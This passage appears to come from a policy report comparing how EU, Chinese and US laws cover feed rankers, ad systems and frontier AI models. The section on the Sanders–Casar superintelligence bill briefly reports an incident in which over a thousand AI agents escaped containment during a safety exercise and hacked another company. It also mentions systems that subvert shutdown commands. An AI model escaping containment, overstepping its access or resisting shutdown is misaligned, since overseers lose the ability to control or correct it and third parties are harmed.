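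Article 34 does cover delivery, since discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, so Ben's best protection under the DSA is an assessment the platform writes about itself.

### Enforcement since 2024

The first case on addictive design finished quickly. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos. TikTok committed to withdrawing the rewards programme from the EU, and by August the Commission had made that commitment binding.

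The cases on the main apps have moved far more slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and published preliminary findings on addictive design two years later. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that endless new content could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to contest them. Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, so the maximum fine could be around $11 billion.

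In July 2026 the Commission made similar findings about Meta (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). The features at issue included infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendation algorithms, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission described a "rabbit hole" effect in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement does this almost by design, because each sad video someone watches to the end raises the predicted chance that they will watch another. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

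Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. The Commission alleges that TikTok did not analyse them properly or put suitable safeguards in place. Officials told journalists that, as far as they knew, no regulator anywhere had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before.

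All these findings were preliminary, and the companies can answer them before any final decision. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November finding as the fifth against TikTok and notes that the company has yet to face far-reaching consequences. The Commission has gone beyond preliminary findings where compliance is easier to check. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because of defects in its ad repository.

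### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a second law that would apply to feeds, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on addictive design, among other things. The proposal and the KIDS Act, a child-safety proposal from September, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

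Consumer law is awkward to apply to free services because it protects commercial decisions, and a person scrolling through a feed is not buying anything. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal addresses this by treating the choice to continue using a service as a "transactional decision". A feed that keeps someone online could then be an unfair practice even if the person never pays.

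Article 17 concerns features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions, and says companies would largely have to let users turn them off. It does not list engagement-optimised ranking. Going by these examples, a newest-first feed with endless scrolling would need an off setting, while a neural ranker that showed twenty posts and then stopped might not.

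The Commission had considered going further. Early options included letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog whose account the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. The Commission also considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It rejected that option partly out of concern for business models and consumer experience, although 58% of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, expects the off switch to end up like cookie banners, with confusing settings and tired users.

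Apple, Google and TikTok argued in the consultation that existing EU law already addresses the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. That is partly true for feeds on the largest platforms, but much less true for smaller services, which have no duty to assess risks under the DSA.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to the concept itself, pointing out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also apply to books and television. The first point matters less than it seems, because a consumer law can restrict a practice whether or not it causes a recognised disorder. The second is a drafting problem, because a company can't easily tell when heavy use of its product becomes excessive.

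A list of banned features would avoid that vagueness, but companies could respond with new features that aren't on the list. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces addictive design to the incentives of engagement-driven business models, and those incentives would remain after a ban on autoplay. The proposal partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission update Article 17 without a new law.

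Article 12, the advertising rule, would extend the DSA's bans on profiled ads for minors and on the use of sensitive data to traders outside online platforms. The Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 12 omits it. The article would not protect people in debt who see more loan ads because they click on them. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the law would apply twelve months after it enters into force.

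### China's rules on algorithmic recommendation

China's Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued rules on algorithmic recommendation in internet services at the end of 2021, effective March 2022. The rules' definition is wider than the DSA's. It covers the use of algorithms to provide information to users and lists five types: generating and synthesising content, personalised pushing, ranking and selecting, searching and filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. The last type includes software that assigns orders to delivery drivers, and a separate article covers those drivers' pay, hours and orders.

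The neural and regression rankers and the ad delivery system all fall under ranking and personalised pushing. The newest-first feed probably counts too, because sorting is a form of ranking and the definition does not require software to learn.

China's rules require providers to tell users that they use algorithmic recommendation and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms. Providers must offer either an option that does not rely on personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendation off. They must also let users select or delete the tags that describe them, so users can edit part of the input to the ranking. Article 38 of the DSA does not require this. The Chinese rules prohibit algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of their algorithms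 with the authorities.

Under other provisions, providers must promote "mainstream values" and are supposed to place approved kinds of content in prominent positions such as the first screen and the trending list. A government that regulates ranking can use the same power to protect users or to steer them, and the Chinese agencies do both in one document. The EU's DSA also touches on politics by requiring platforms to consider risks to elections, but it does not give officials a list of views to promote.

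### Addictive feeds in California and New York

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, define an addictive feed as, roughly, a service or part of one that selects or prioritises several pieces of user-generated or user-shared media based on information associated with the user or the user's device. The definitions do not refer to AI or require evidence that the feed is addictive.

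Under the rule's exemptions, a platform may use search terms that it does not keep linked to the user, and it may respect privacy and accessibility settings. It may also show posts from accounts the user has expressly asked to follow, as long as it does not use other information about the user to order them. Private messages and the next item in a series from the same source are also exempt.

Two hypothetical feeds show how much this differs from a definition of AI. The first follows a staff-written rule that puts football first for anyone who watched a football video yesterday. It is an addictive feed but not AI under the EU definition. The second uses a neural network to rank videos by predicted popularity with the whole public and shows everyone the same list. It is AI but not an addictive feed, because it uses no information about the individual viewer.

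Under SB 976, platforms need verifiable parental consent before they show a minor an addictive feed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that the law also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day and turns off personalisation by default. From 2027, operators must also assess whether users are minors.

New York's act likewise lets parents consent to personalised feeds, and to notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. The state's detailed regulations, published in July 2026, require large platforms to use third-party systems to establish users' ages, according to Vielkind (2026) in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*.

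The four test systems come out differently under each approach.

| System | EU Digital Services Act | China's 2022 rules | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural feed ranker | Recommender system | Covered | Addictive feed |
| Regression feed ranker | Recommender system | Covered | Addictive feed |
| Newest-first feed | Recommender system | Probably covered | Exempt |
| Ad delivery system | Advertising rules | Covered | Unclear |

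In the American column, it is unclear whether the ad delivery system is covered, because the laws concern media that users generate or share. A shop that posts a video from its own account and then pays to promote it looks like a user, but an advertiser who only buys space might not count as one.

No column in the table separates neural rankers from regression rankers. The EU and the two states also both make an allowance for newest-first feeds, but at different stages. The DSA counts such a feed as a recommender system and then accepts it as the non-profiled option, while the states exempt it from the start.

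### Whether a feed is speech

Unlike the DSA, the American laws are constrained by the First Amendment, which protects free speech, including the speech of companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that this protection covers a platform's choices about which posts to allow. The Court expressly did not decide whether it also covers feeds that respond solely to how users behave.

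NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged SB 976 and lost on the feed provisions. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a rule about hiding like counts. But it decided that NetChoice could not argue on its members' behalf that their feeds are expressive, because that depends on how each company's algorithm works. Meta, Google and TikTok then pursued their own cases.

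On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed provisions, finding that the companies were unlikely to win. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows cat videos because software predicts that the user will watch them, whereas removing posts about self-harm involves a value judgement. Later that month a judge again declined to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

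The mirror comparison fits some feeds better than others. X was not one of the three companies, but its public code helps test the comparison. The predicted probabilities reflect the viewer, but the discounts and boosts that X applies afterwards reflect its own ideas about what a feed should contain. A court could find some expression in those choices, which would make a law restricting the whole feed harder to defend.

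Platforms have reason to emphasise the role of rules and staff judgements in their feeds, because the more a feed depends on them, the stronger the claims that it is speech in the United States and not AI in the EU. To use both arguments, a company would have to show that its predictions hardly matter, which would be difficult for any large feed.

The companies asked the Ninth Circuit in September to block the law (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief arguing that teenagers have their own right to receive other people's posts, and that SB 976 makes them get a parent's permission to see recommended ones (Mackey, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, 2026). This argument does not depend on whether the platforms are speaking. Judge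 Davila's mirror comparison does not answer it, since the posts in the feed are plainly somebody's speech. California's best reply is that teenagers can still search for any post and follow any account. In its October brief, the state argued that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

Both states face newer lawsuits. In September 2026 California's governor signed AB 1709, which bars platforms from offering what it defines as addictive features to users under 16. Google, Meta and TikTok sued separately on 4 November, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). All three rely on free speech and on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and Google also stresses parental choice.

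NetChoice has asked a federal judge to block New York's rules before they take effect on 25 January 2027, as *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026) reports. New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its judges do not have to follow the California rulings. They may still ask whether a trade group can sue on behalf of companies whose feeds work in different ways.

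### Smaller services and weak duties

Under the EU's user threshold, a platform with 40 million EU users must explain the main parameters of its ranking, but it need not offer a ranking option not based on profiling or assess systemic risk. A platform with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover does not have to explain its ranking at all. The threshold is reasonable for effects on elections, which depend on reach. It is harder to justify for harm to individual users, because someone whose feed keeps showing them videos about self-harm is no safer on a smaller app. Article 28 narrows the gap for children by requiring every platform open to minors, except those small firms, to take proportionate measures for children's safety. SB 976 has no minimum number of users.

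The complaint that the duties are procedural is fair for Article 27, which a platform can satisfy with a few sentences, but only partly fair for Articles 34 and 35. The Commission used those two articles to challenge the logic of TikTok's feed, and TikTok's own risk assessments were part of the evidence. But the Commission reached that preliminary finding two years and eight months after opening its case. A rule like New York's is quicker to apply, because an inspector only has to establish what data the feed uses and whether a parent agreed.

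Laws about ranking also have limits. They don't cover a bank's credit scores, and a definition written for current feeds can fail to cover later ones. SB 976, for example, covers media that users generate or share. If a platform filled a feed with videos made by its own software and chose among them using a teenager's viewing history, it could argue that the law didn't apply to the feed.

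## The case for safety duties only on the largest general models

Laws on hiring, lending and feeds regulate software used for specific purposes. Some legislators worry more about models that can do almost any task, including helping someone build a biological weapon. A list of covered uses doesn't address that risk, because nobody sells a model for making weapons, and the model has the ability no matter who deploys it. On this view, safety duties should apply only to the developers of frontier models, the few general-purpose models trained with an enormous amount of computation.

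California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, is the leading American example of limiting safety duties to the largest general models. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers, and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with transparency and building evidence for later rules.

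Training computation is a convenient trigger for safety duties because it is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training examples, and a company has to plan it before training starts. A computation threshold also settles whether the duties cover regression models. A platform that fits a logistic regression with 100 inputs to a billion posts, using five operations per input and going through the data twenty times, performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations. The threshold in SB 53 is 10<sup>26</sup>, ten trillion times as many, so no bank would need to lobby for an exemption for its regression models.

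### The definitions in California, New York and the EU

SB 53 uses the same broad, OECD-style definition of AI as California's AB 2885, then narrows it twice. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

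Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and assess catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold with a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions of foundation and frontier models and its revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California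 allows fifteen days.

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models at two levels. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries systemic risk, which brings heavier duties.

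| Rule | Computation | Generality | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10<sup>23</sup>, as a guide | Generates language, or images or video from text; many tasks | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10<sup>25</sup>, presumed | Must already be a general-purpose model | Evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, security |
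| California and New York | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Broad data, general output, many tasks | Model reports, incident reports; safety framework for the largest companies |

In the EU, a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually capable, and one trained with more can be excluded if it does only one thing. The Commission's examples of excluded models include a chess player, a weather model and a speech transcriber, each trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

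### Meta's advertising model

Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is one of the largest ranking models in the world. It learns from ads and user behavior, and passes what it learns to hundreds of smaller models that predict how people will respond to ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2025) called it the largest foundation model for recommendation in the industry, trained at the scale of a large language model. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), training runs on several thousand of the newest chips at 20–25% of their peak speed, and the computation grew fourfold in a year.

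Meta gives no total, but a rough one is easy to work out. Assume 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 25%:

$$5{,}000 \times 2 \times 10^{15} \times 0.25 = 2.5 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations per second}$$

At that rate, training passes 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 11 hours, 10<sup>25</sup> in 46 days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 15 months. The number of chips and their speed are guesses, but they would have to be far too high for GEM to fall below the lowest threshold. Meta keeps training the model on new data, so the total keeps rising. If Meta quadrupled the computing power again, training would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in less than four months.

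GEM's lack of generality therefore excludes it, whereas its size doesn't in the EU and may not for long in California. GEM predicts clicks and purchases and doesn't generate language, so it resembles the chess-playing model in the Commission's example. Under California's definition, a lawyer could argue that GEM's data are broad, and even that feeding hundreds of other models makes it adaptable. But those models all predict responses to ads, and nobody designed GEM for "generality of output". Meta calls GEM a "foundation model", but that has no legal effect.

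A 2025 bill in Congress omits the generality condition. It covers any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, a threshold meant to exclude routine commercial AI, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This ad model is routine and commercial, but it could cross the threshold if its training ran long enough.

Counting parameters would separate the two kinds of model even less well. *LFM4Ads* (2025) describes an advertising model on the Chinese service Weixin with four terabytes of parameters. At four bytes each, that is a trillion parameters, a thousand times the billion that the preamble to the EU AI Act treats as a sign of generality. But the Weixin model needs only about 1.45 billion operations per prediction, because most of its parameters sit in lookup tables. Training usually takes around three times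 as many operations per example as prediction, so training on a trillion examples would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a twentieth of the EU's lower threshold.

GEM's position could change. Meta wants a single model to rank both posts and ads, but that model would still only do ranking. Meta also plans to have GEM reason and support automated agents for advertisers. If GEM also started writing the ads or planning campaigns, it would be much harder to decide whether it is a general model.

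### Rankers built on language models

Some deployed rankers already contain a language model, which makes the boundary harder to place. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta. A large model condenses a user's long history into 2,048 numbers and stores them. When the user opens the app, a smaller model combines those numbers with recent activity to rank ads. Part of the input comes from fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, which convert the content of ads and posts into numbers representing its meaning. In tests, deepening the ranker from one layer to four cut its prediction error by about 0.12% with this content information and 0.07% without it.

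The ranker is small compared with frontier models. A typical large version uses about 12 billion operations per example, and the experiments used 30 billion examples. Including the extra computation needed for training, the total is roughly 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a hundredth of the EU's lower threshold. Under the EU rules, any duties would therefore come from the LLaMA model that supplies the input.

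Other rankers use the same method as a language model but don't contain a large one. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports live tests of a system that generates candidate ads much as a chatbot generates text. The system's largest version had 320 million parameters, and it is no more general than a ranker that scores ads one by one.

The clearest case for coverage would be a platform that fine-tunes a frontier model to rank posts. X's move to a recommender built on Grok, which the Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, may be an example. Duties under the AI Act then depend on who did the fine-tuning. If the original developer did it, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue. Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than about a third of the original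 computation. If the base model was trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold is about 10<sup>26</sup>, so a platform that used 10<sup>22</sup> to teach it to rank would have no duties as a model provider.

In the EU, a developer cannot avoid safety duties just by keeping a model in-house, because the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it sells or offers. California defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a platform could argue that people scrolling through a feed never receive the model. California still requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

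### What the base model's duties cover

Even when the law fully covers the base model, the duties have almost nothing to do with how posts are ranked. The documentation the EU requires covers training, testing, copyright and the information that other companies need to build on the model. In California, a developer must list intended uses, so a report might mention "ranking social media posts", but it would not include the weight given to likes. X could raise that weight, as it did in late 2026, without changing any safety report about Grok.

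The EU's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If the regression feed ranker can produce the same harmful feed as a general-purpose model, the harm is hardly specific to an advanced model. The definition would fit better if the general-purpose model worked out from a person's posts which argument would change their mind, and chose what to show them accordingly. A provider would have good reason to assess that ability before release.

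California's definition of catastrophic risk is much further from covering feeds. It requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A gradual shift in political opinion, like the one Gauthier and colleagues measured on X, involves none of these harms or actions.

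### Defining superintelligence by its traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. The bill defines the banned systems by what they can do, with no computation threshold. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams reports that the prohibited capabilities also include subverting shutdown commands.

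GEM would also fall outside this definition. It surely predicts clicks better than any person could, but it predicts only clicks and similar outcomes. Today's general models may fall within the definition. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise existing AI, and the wording partly supports this criticism. General chatbots already match people on many separate tasks, and the phrase "can easily be modified" extends the definition to systems that fall slightly short.

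The sponsors would probably not see all of this as a problem. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that their announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. If existing systems already show a dangerous trait, a law against that trait ought to reach them. The label is easier to criticize, because a ban on "superintelligence" sounds like a ban on something nobody has built yet.

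A model's traits are closer to what people fear than the computation used to train it, but they are harder to test in advance. A developer can estimate the computation before buying the chips but may discover a trait only after training. California's legislators required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell beforehand that they are covered and whether outsiders can check.

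The drawback is that the threshold can go out of date. The European Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, and better methods can produce the same ability with less computation. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a foundation model. Under the final act, the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

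### Harm below the thresholds

Critics of this approach can point out that training computation doesn't measure reach, and that feeds already affect millions of people using models far below any threshold. The ranked feed that moved X users' political views in 2023 was nowhere near a frontier model. Xiong and colleagues report that their system increased conversions, such as purchases after seeing an ad, by 4.3% on Facebook's feed and short videos. The increase was worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and rankers of this kind took about a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold to train. More purchases are not a harm in themselves, but the increase shows how much a modest model can change behaviour when it has billions of users.

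Supporters can reply that a lower threshold would not fix this. At 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a law would cover Meta's ranker along with many models that nobody worries about. It would still miss the regression feed ranker at 10<sup>13</sup>, which can put the same posts in the same order. Feeds need their own rule, and California's legislators never claimed that SB 53 was one. They acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. New York's legislators specified that the RAISE Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

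This is a good answer in the EU, where the Digital Services Act covers ranking systems whatever technology they use. It is much less reassuring in the United States, where few states regulate how platforms rank adults' feeds and proposals to override state AI laws could remove some existing protections.

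## Whether the definition or the list of covered uses decides

Supporters of a broad definition of AI argue that it does little harm, because a company has duties only if someone puts its system to a covered use. Banks and insurers have fought for a narrower definition because they expect the definition to determine their duties. The EU AI Act is a good test of these views, since its definition includes most machine-learned feeds but its lists of covered uses include very few.

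The European Commission's overview of the Act classes the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU as minimal or no risk, and the Act sets no specific rules for these beyond a light duty on AI literacy. The Commission expects most systems to avoid the high-risk rules even within Annex III's eight sensitive areas, such as employment and law enforcement, because only certain uses in each area count. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but software that assigns office desks is not.

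### How a system becomes high-risk

A provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, does its own classification before release. It checks whether the system meets the definition of AI, and then whether the system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. If both are true, the provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3), unless the system profiles people.

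The European Commission would determine a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents together. A line in the terms of service that rules out recruitment does not help a company whose website shows recruiters using the product. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not clearly exclude the listed uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the purpose. A customer that changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk to a listed use takes on the provider's duties.

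Article 6(3) exempts four kinds of task:

- narrow procedural work, such as scheduling interviews
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the wording of a manager's promotion report
- checking completed decisions for unusual patterns
- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official

The Commission interprets all four narrowly. It does not treat scoring or ranking data as merely procedural, because ranking involves judgement. It also does not count a system as preparatory if it recommends an outcome in a particular case.

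The rule denying the four exemptions to systems that profile people matters more for feeds and ads, because learned feed rankers and the ad delivery system profile every user. Such a system is high-risk if its purpose is on the list, and otherwise none of the high-risk duties apply.

Providers that claim an exemption must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to escape the rules.

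The European Commission's proposal to judge linked components together would stop a bank from hiding a neural network behind a regression. It would also treat an ad system's prediction model and its auction as one system, so a platform could not avoid the definition by dividing its software. Neither component alone could have shown Ana a job and Ben a pair of shoes. A tool that resizes the advertiser's pictures could stay outside the system, because it is separable and does not affect who sees the ad.

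### The examples in the 2026 draft

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Most of their examples on ranking and advertising pair a system that falls under Annex III with a similar one that does not.

| Subject | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job ads | Choosing which social media users see a vacancy, from their browsing and characteristics | Placing a vacancy according to the content of the web page; promoting the employer's image without a vacancy |
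| Job matching | An employment agency's system that ranks candidates and suggests vacancies | A tool that a candidate uses to rank vacancies |
| Self-employed work | Ranking service providers for customers; adjusting drivers' pay by their ratings | Telling couriers where demand will be high, with no penalty for ignoring it |
| Elections | Targeting and delivering political ads; voting advice tools that infer | A general feed that also recommends political posts; questionnaires with fixed scoring |

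### Job advertisements

Annex III lists placing targeted job advertisements as a form of recruitment. The Commission's reason is that targeting determines who learns about a vacancy and who feels encouraged to apply. Ben lost that chance when he saw shoes instead of the job advertisement. Colorado's 2026 act excludes advertising, and New York City's hiring law protects only people who have applied, so the EU is the first jurisdiction covered so far whose AI law gives his case special treatment.

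In the social media example, the advertiser supplies criteria such as age, education or sector, and the system identifies and prioritises people who meet them. This covers delivery as well as targeting, so the platform's delivery system would still be on the list even if a recruitment agency selected every adult in Lyon. The system is always high-risk if it profiles users, and otherwise is high-risk if it meaningfully affects access to jobs or could lead to discrimination.

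Once the rules apply, the platform would have to examine its training data for bias, document the system and give trained staff the power to intervene. The Act also requires organisations to tell people when a listed system is used to help make decisions about them. It is doubtful that Ben would receive such a notice, because a platform could say that its decision was about an advertising slot, not about him.

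The list of covered uses leaves out three kinds of job advertising. The first is an ad placed according to the page it appears on and shown to everyone who opens that page, such as a hospital's nursing vacancy on a nursing journal's website. The second is an ad restricted by a genuine requirement, such as a lorry licence for a driving job, but not by a merely preferred profile. The third is employer branding, which presents a company as a good place to work without advertising a post.

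Employer branding is the easiest of the three exclusions to abuse. A company could show its branding mainly to young men and link it to a page of open positions. The Commission limits this exclusion to ads that "do not in practice relate to a vacancy", and its example assumes a non-discriminatory campaign. The link would probably bring the ad back onto the list. It is less clear whether the ad is covered if the page only describes the company and viewers have to search for vacancies themselves.

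Most ad delivery systems carry ads for both shoes and jobs, and a high-risk classification applies to the whole system. A platform might argue that it built its software to sell advertising, not to recruit anyone. That argument might have worked under Virginia's vetoed bill, which covered only systems specifically intended for important decisions, but it would probably fail in the EU, because a platform that accepts job ads presents its system as suitable for them. The platform could bring the whole system up to the high-risk standard, refuse job ads, or use separate software to place them by page content. The last option seems the cheapest, and it would give two people who opened the same page the same chance of seeing a job ad there.

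### Ranking vacancies and ranking workers

The draft treats tools that rank vacancies differently depending on who controls them. A candidate who gives a program a list of skills and asks it for the best openings is using their own tool, and only they see the results. An employment agency's system is high-risk even when it suggests vacancies to jobseekers, because caseworkers rely on it and it affects which vacancies people hear about.

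A commercial recruitment site falls between these two. Jobseekers start the search, but employers may pay to appear higher in the results. If payment changes who sees a vacancy, the ranking looks much more like a targeted job ad than a tool the candidate controls. The Commission has no example of this kind.

A recommender system can also be high-risk when it ranks people. The Commission's example is a platform where consumers look for self-employed people for various tasks, and an AI system decides which ones each consumer sees. The ranking affects these workers' future work and income, so the platform cannot claim an exemption. Other examples are a tutoring platform that suspends teachers whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and a ride-hailing company that lowers the pay of drivers with poor ratings.

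The definition still decides some of these cases. A platform that sorts plumbers by average star rating uses a rule its staff wrote, and sorting a database is not AI under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The platform would have no duties under the Act, even if a plumber rated 4.6 lost most of the work by appearing below one rated 4.7 in every search. If the platform instead used a learned model to predict which plumber each customer would book, the system would be high-risk even if it produced the same order.

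### Whether a feed can be a creator's employer

Many people earn money from videos or posts, and a feed ranker determines how many viewers they reach. Suppose a platform pays a creator €2 per thousand views, and her 500,000 monthly views earn her €1,000. If the platform changes its ranking weights and her views fall to 200,000, her income falls to €400. A system that cut a ride-hailing driver's pay by the same 60% would be classed as high-risk.

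Annex III covers "access to self-employment", which the European Commission reads as including freelancers and independent professionals whenever their access to work depends on an AI system, whatever their contract. The Commission also wants authorities to judge decisions about working relationships by their effect, not their form. A creator who shares advertising revenue with a platform under a standing agreement can reasonably claim to be in such a relationship.

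The arguments against coverage are stronger for the ranker itself. The Act classifies a system by its provider's stated purpose, and the platform's documents describe a system that picks videos for viewers. Viewers also don't hire the people they watch. In a footnote on public tenders, the Commission distinguishes between evaluating a self-employed person's offer and evaluating the person, and a video resembles the offer. Under the same footnote, however, a system that in effect selects or excludes the person is covered. X's rules discount an author's second post and give little-known accounts some exposure. Because these rules are about authors, they weaken the claim that a ranker judges only posts.

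A court would probably find that the ranker falls outside the list of covered uses. The Commission mentions journalists and designers among self-employed people but gives no example involving a feed. But the software that admits creators to a revenue-sharing programme, lowers their rate or suspends their accounts is much closer to the tutoring and ride-hailing examples, and a provider would be unwise to assume that it is exempt.

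### Elections and ordinary feeds

Annex III also lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Under the draft, this covers systems that optimise the targeting and delivery of political ads, "including specialised recommender systems". Most of these systems profile voters, so they can't be exempt. Campaign tools whose output voters never see, such as a program that schedules rallies, are not on the list.

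General recommender systems that show political posts among other content are not high-risk, which excludes both the neural feed ranker and the regression feed ranker. The Commission accepts that these feeds may influence political opinions, but they are not intended to. Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's ranked feed moved users' views would not change the result, because the test is what the provider intended. By the same test, a political ad system is high-risk even if it persuades nobody.

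Intention covers turnout as well as the choice of party. If a platform uses a learned model to pick the users most likely to vote if they see a reminder, and shows the reminder only to them, that system seems to be on the list, even if the platform favours no party.

A test based on stated purpose works badly when a platform hides its purpose. The main evidence of purpose is the platform's instructions and sales material, which would not mention it if the platform secretly ranked posts supporting one candidate higher. Other rules would have to deal with such a feed, including the Article 5 bans and the Digital Services Act.

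The European Parliament voted to list the recommender systems of the largest platforms, but the final Act omits them. The Commission reviews the list in Annex III every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Ranking political posts might fit under democratic processes, but ranking that keeps teenagers watching for hours fits none of the eight, so covering it would take an amendment by Parliament and the Council.

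### Voting advice tools, where the definition decides

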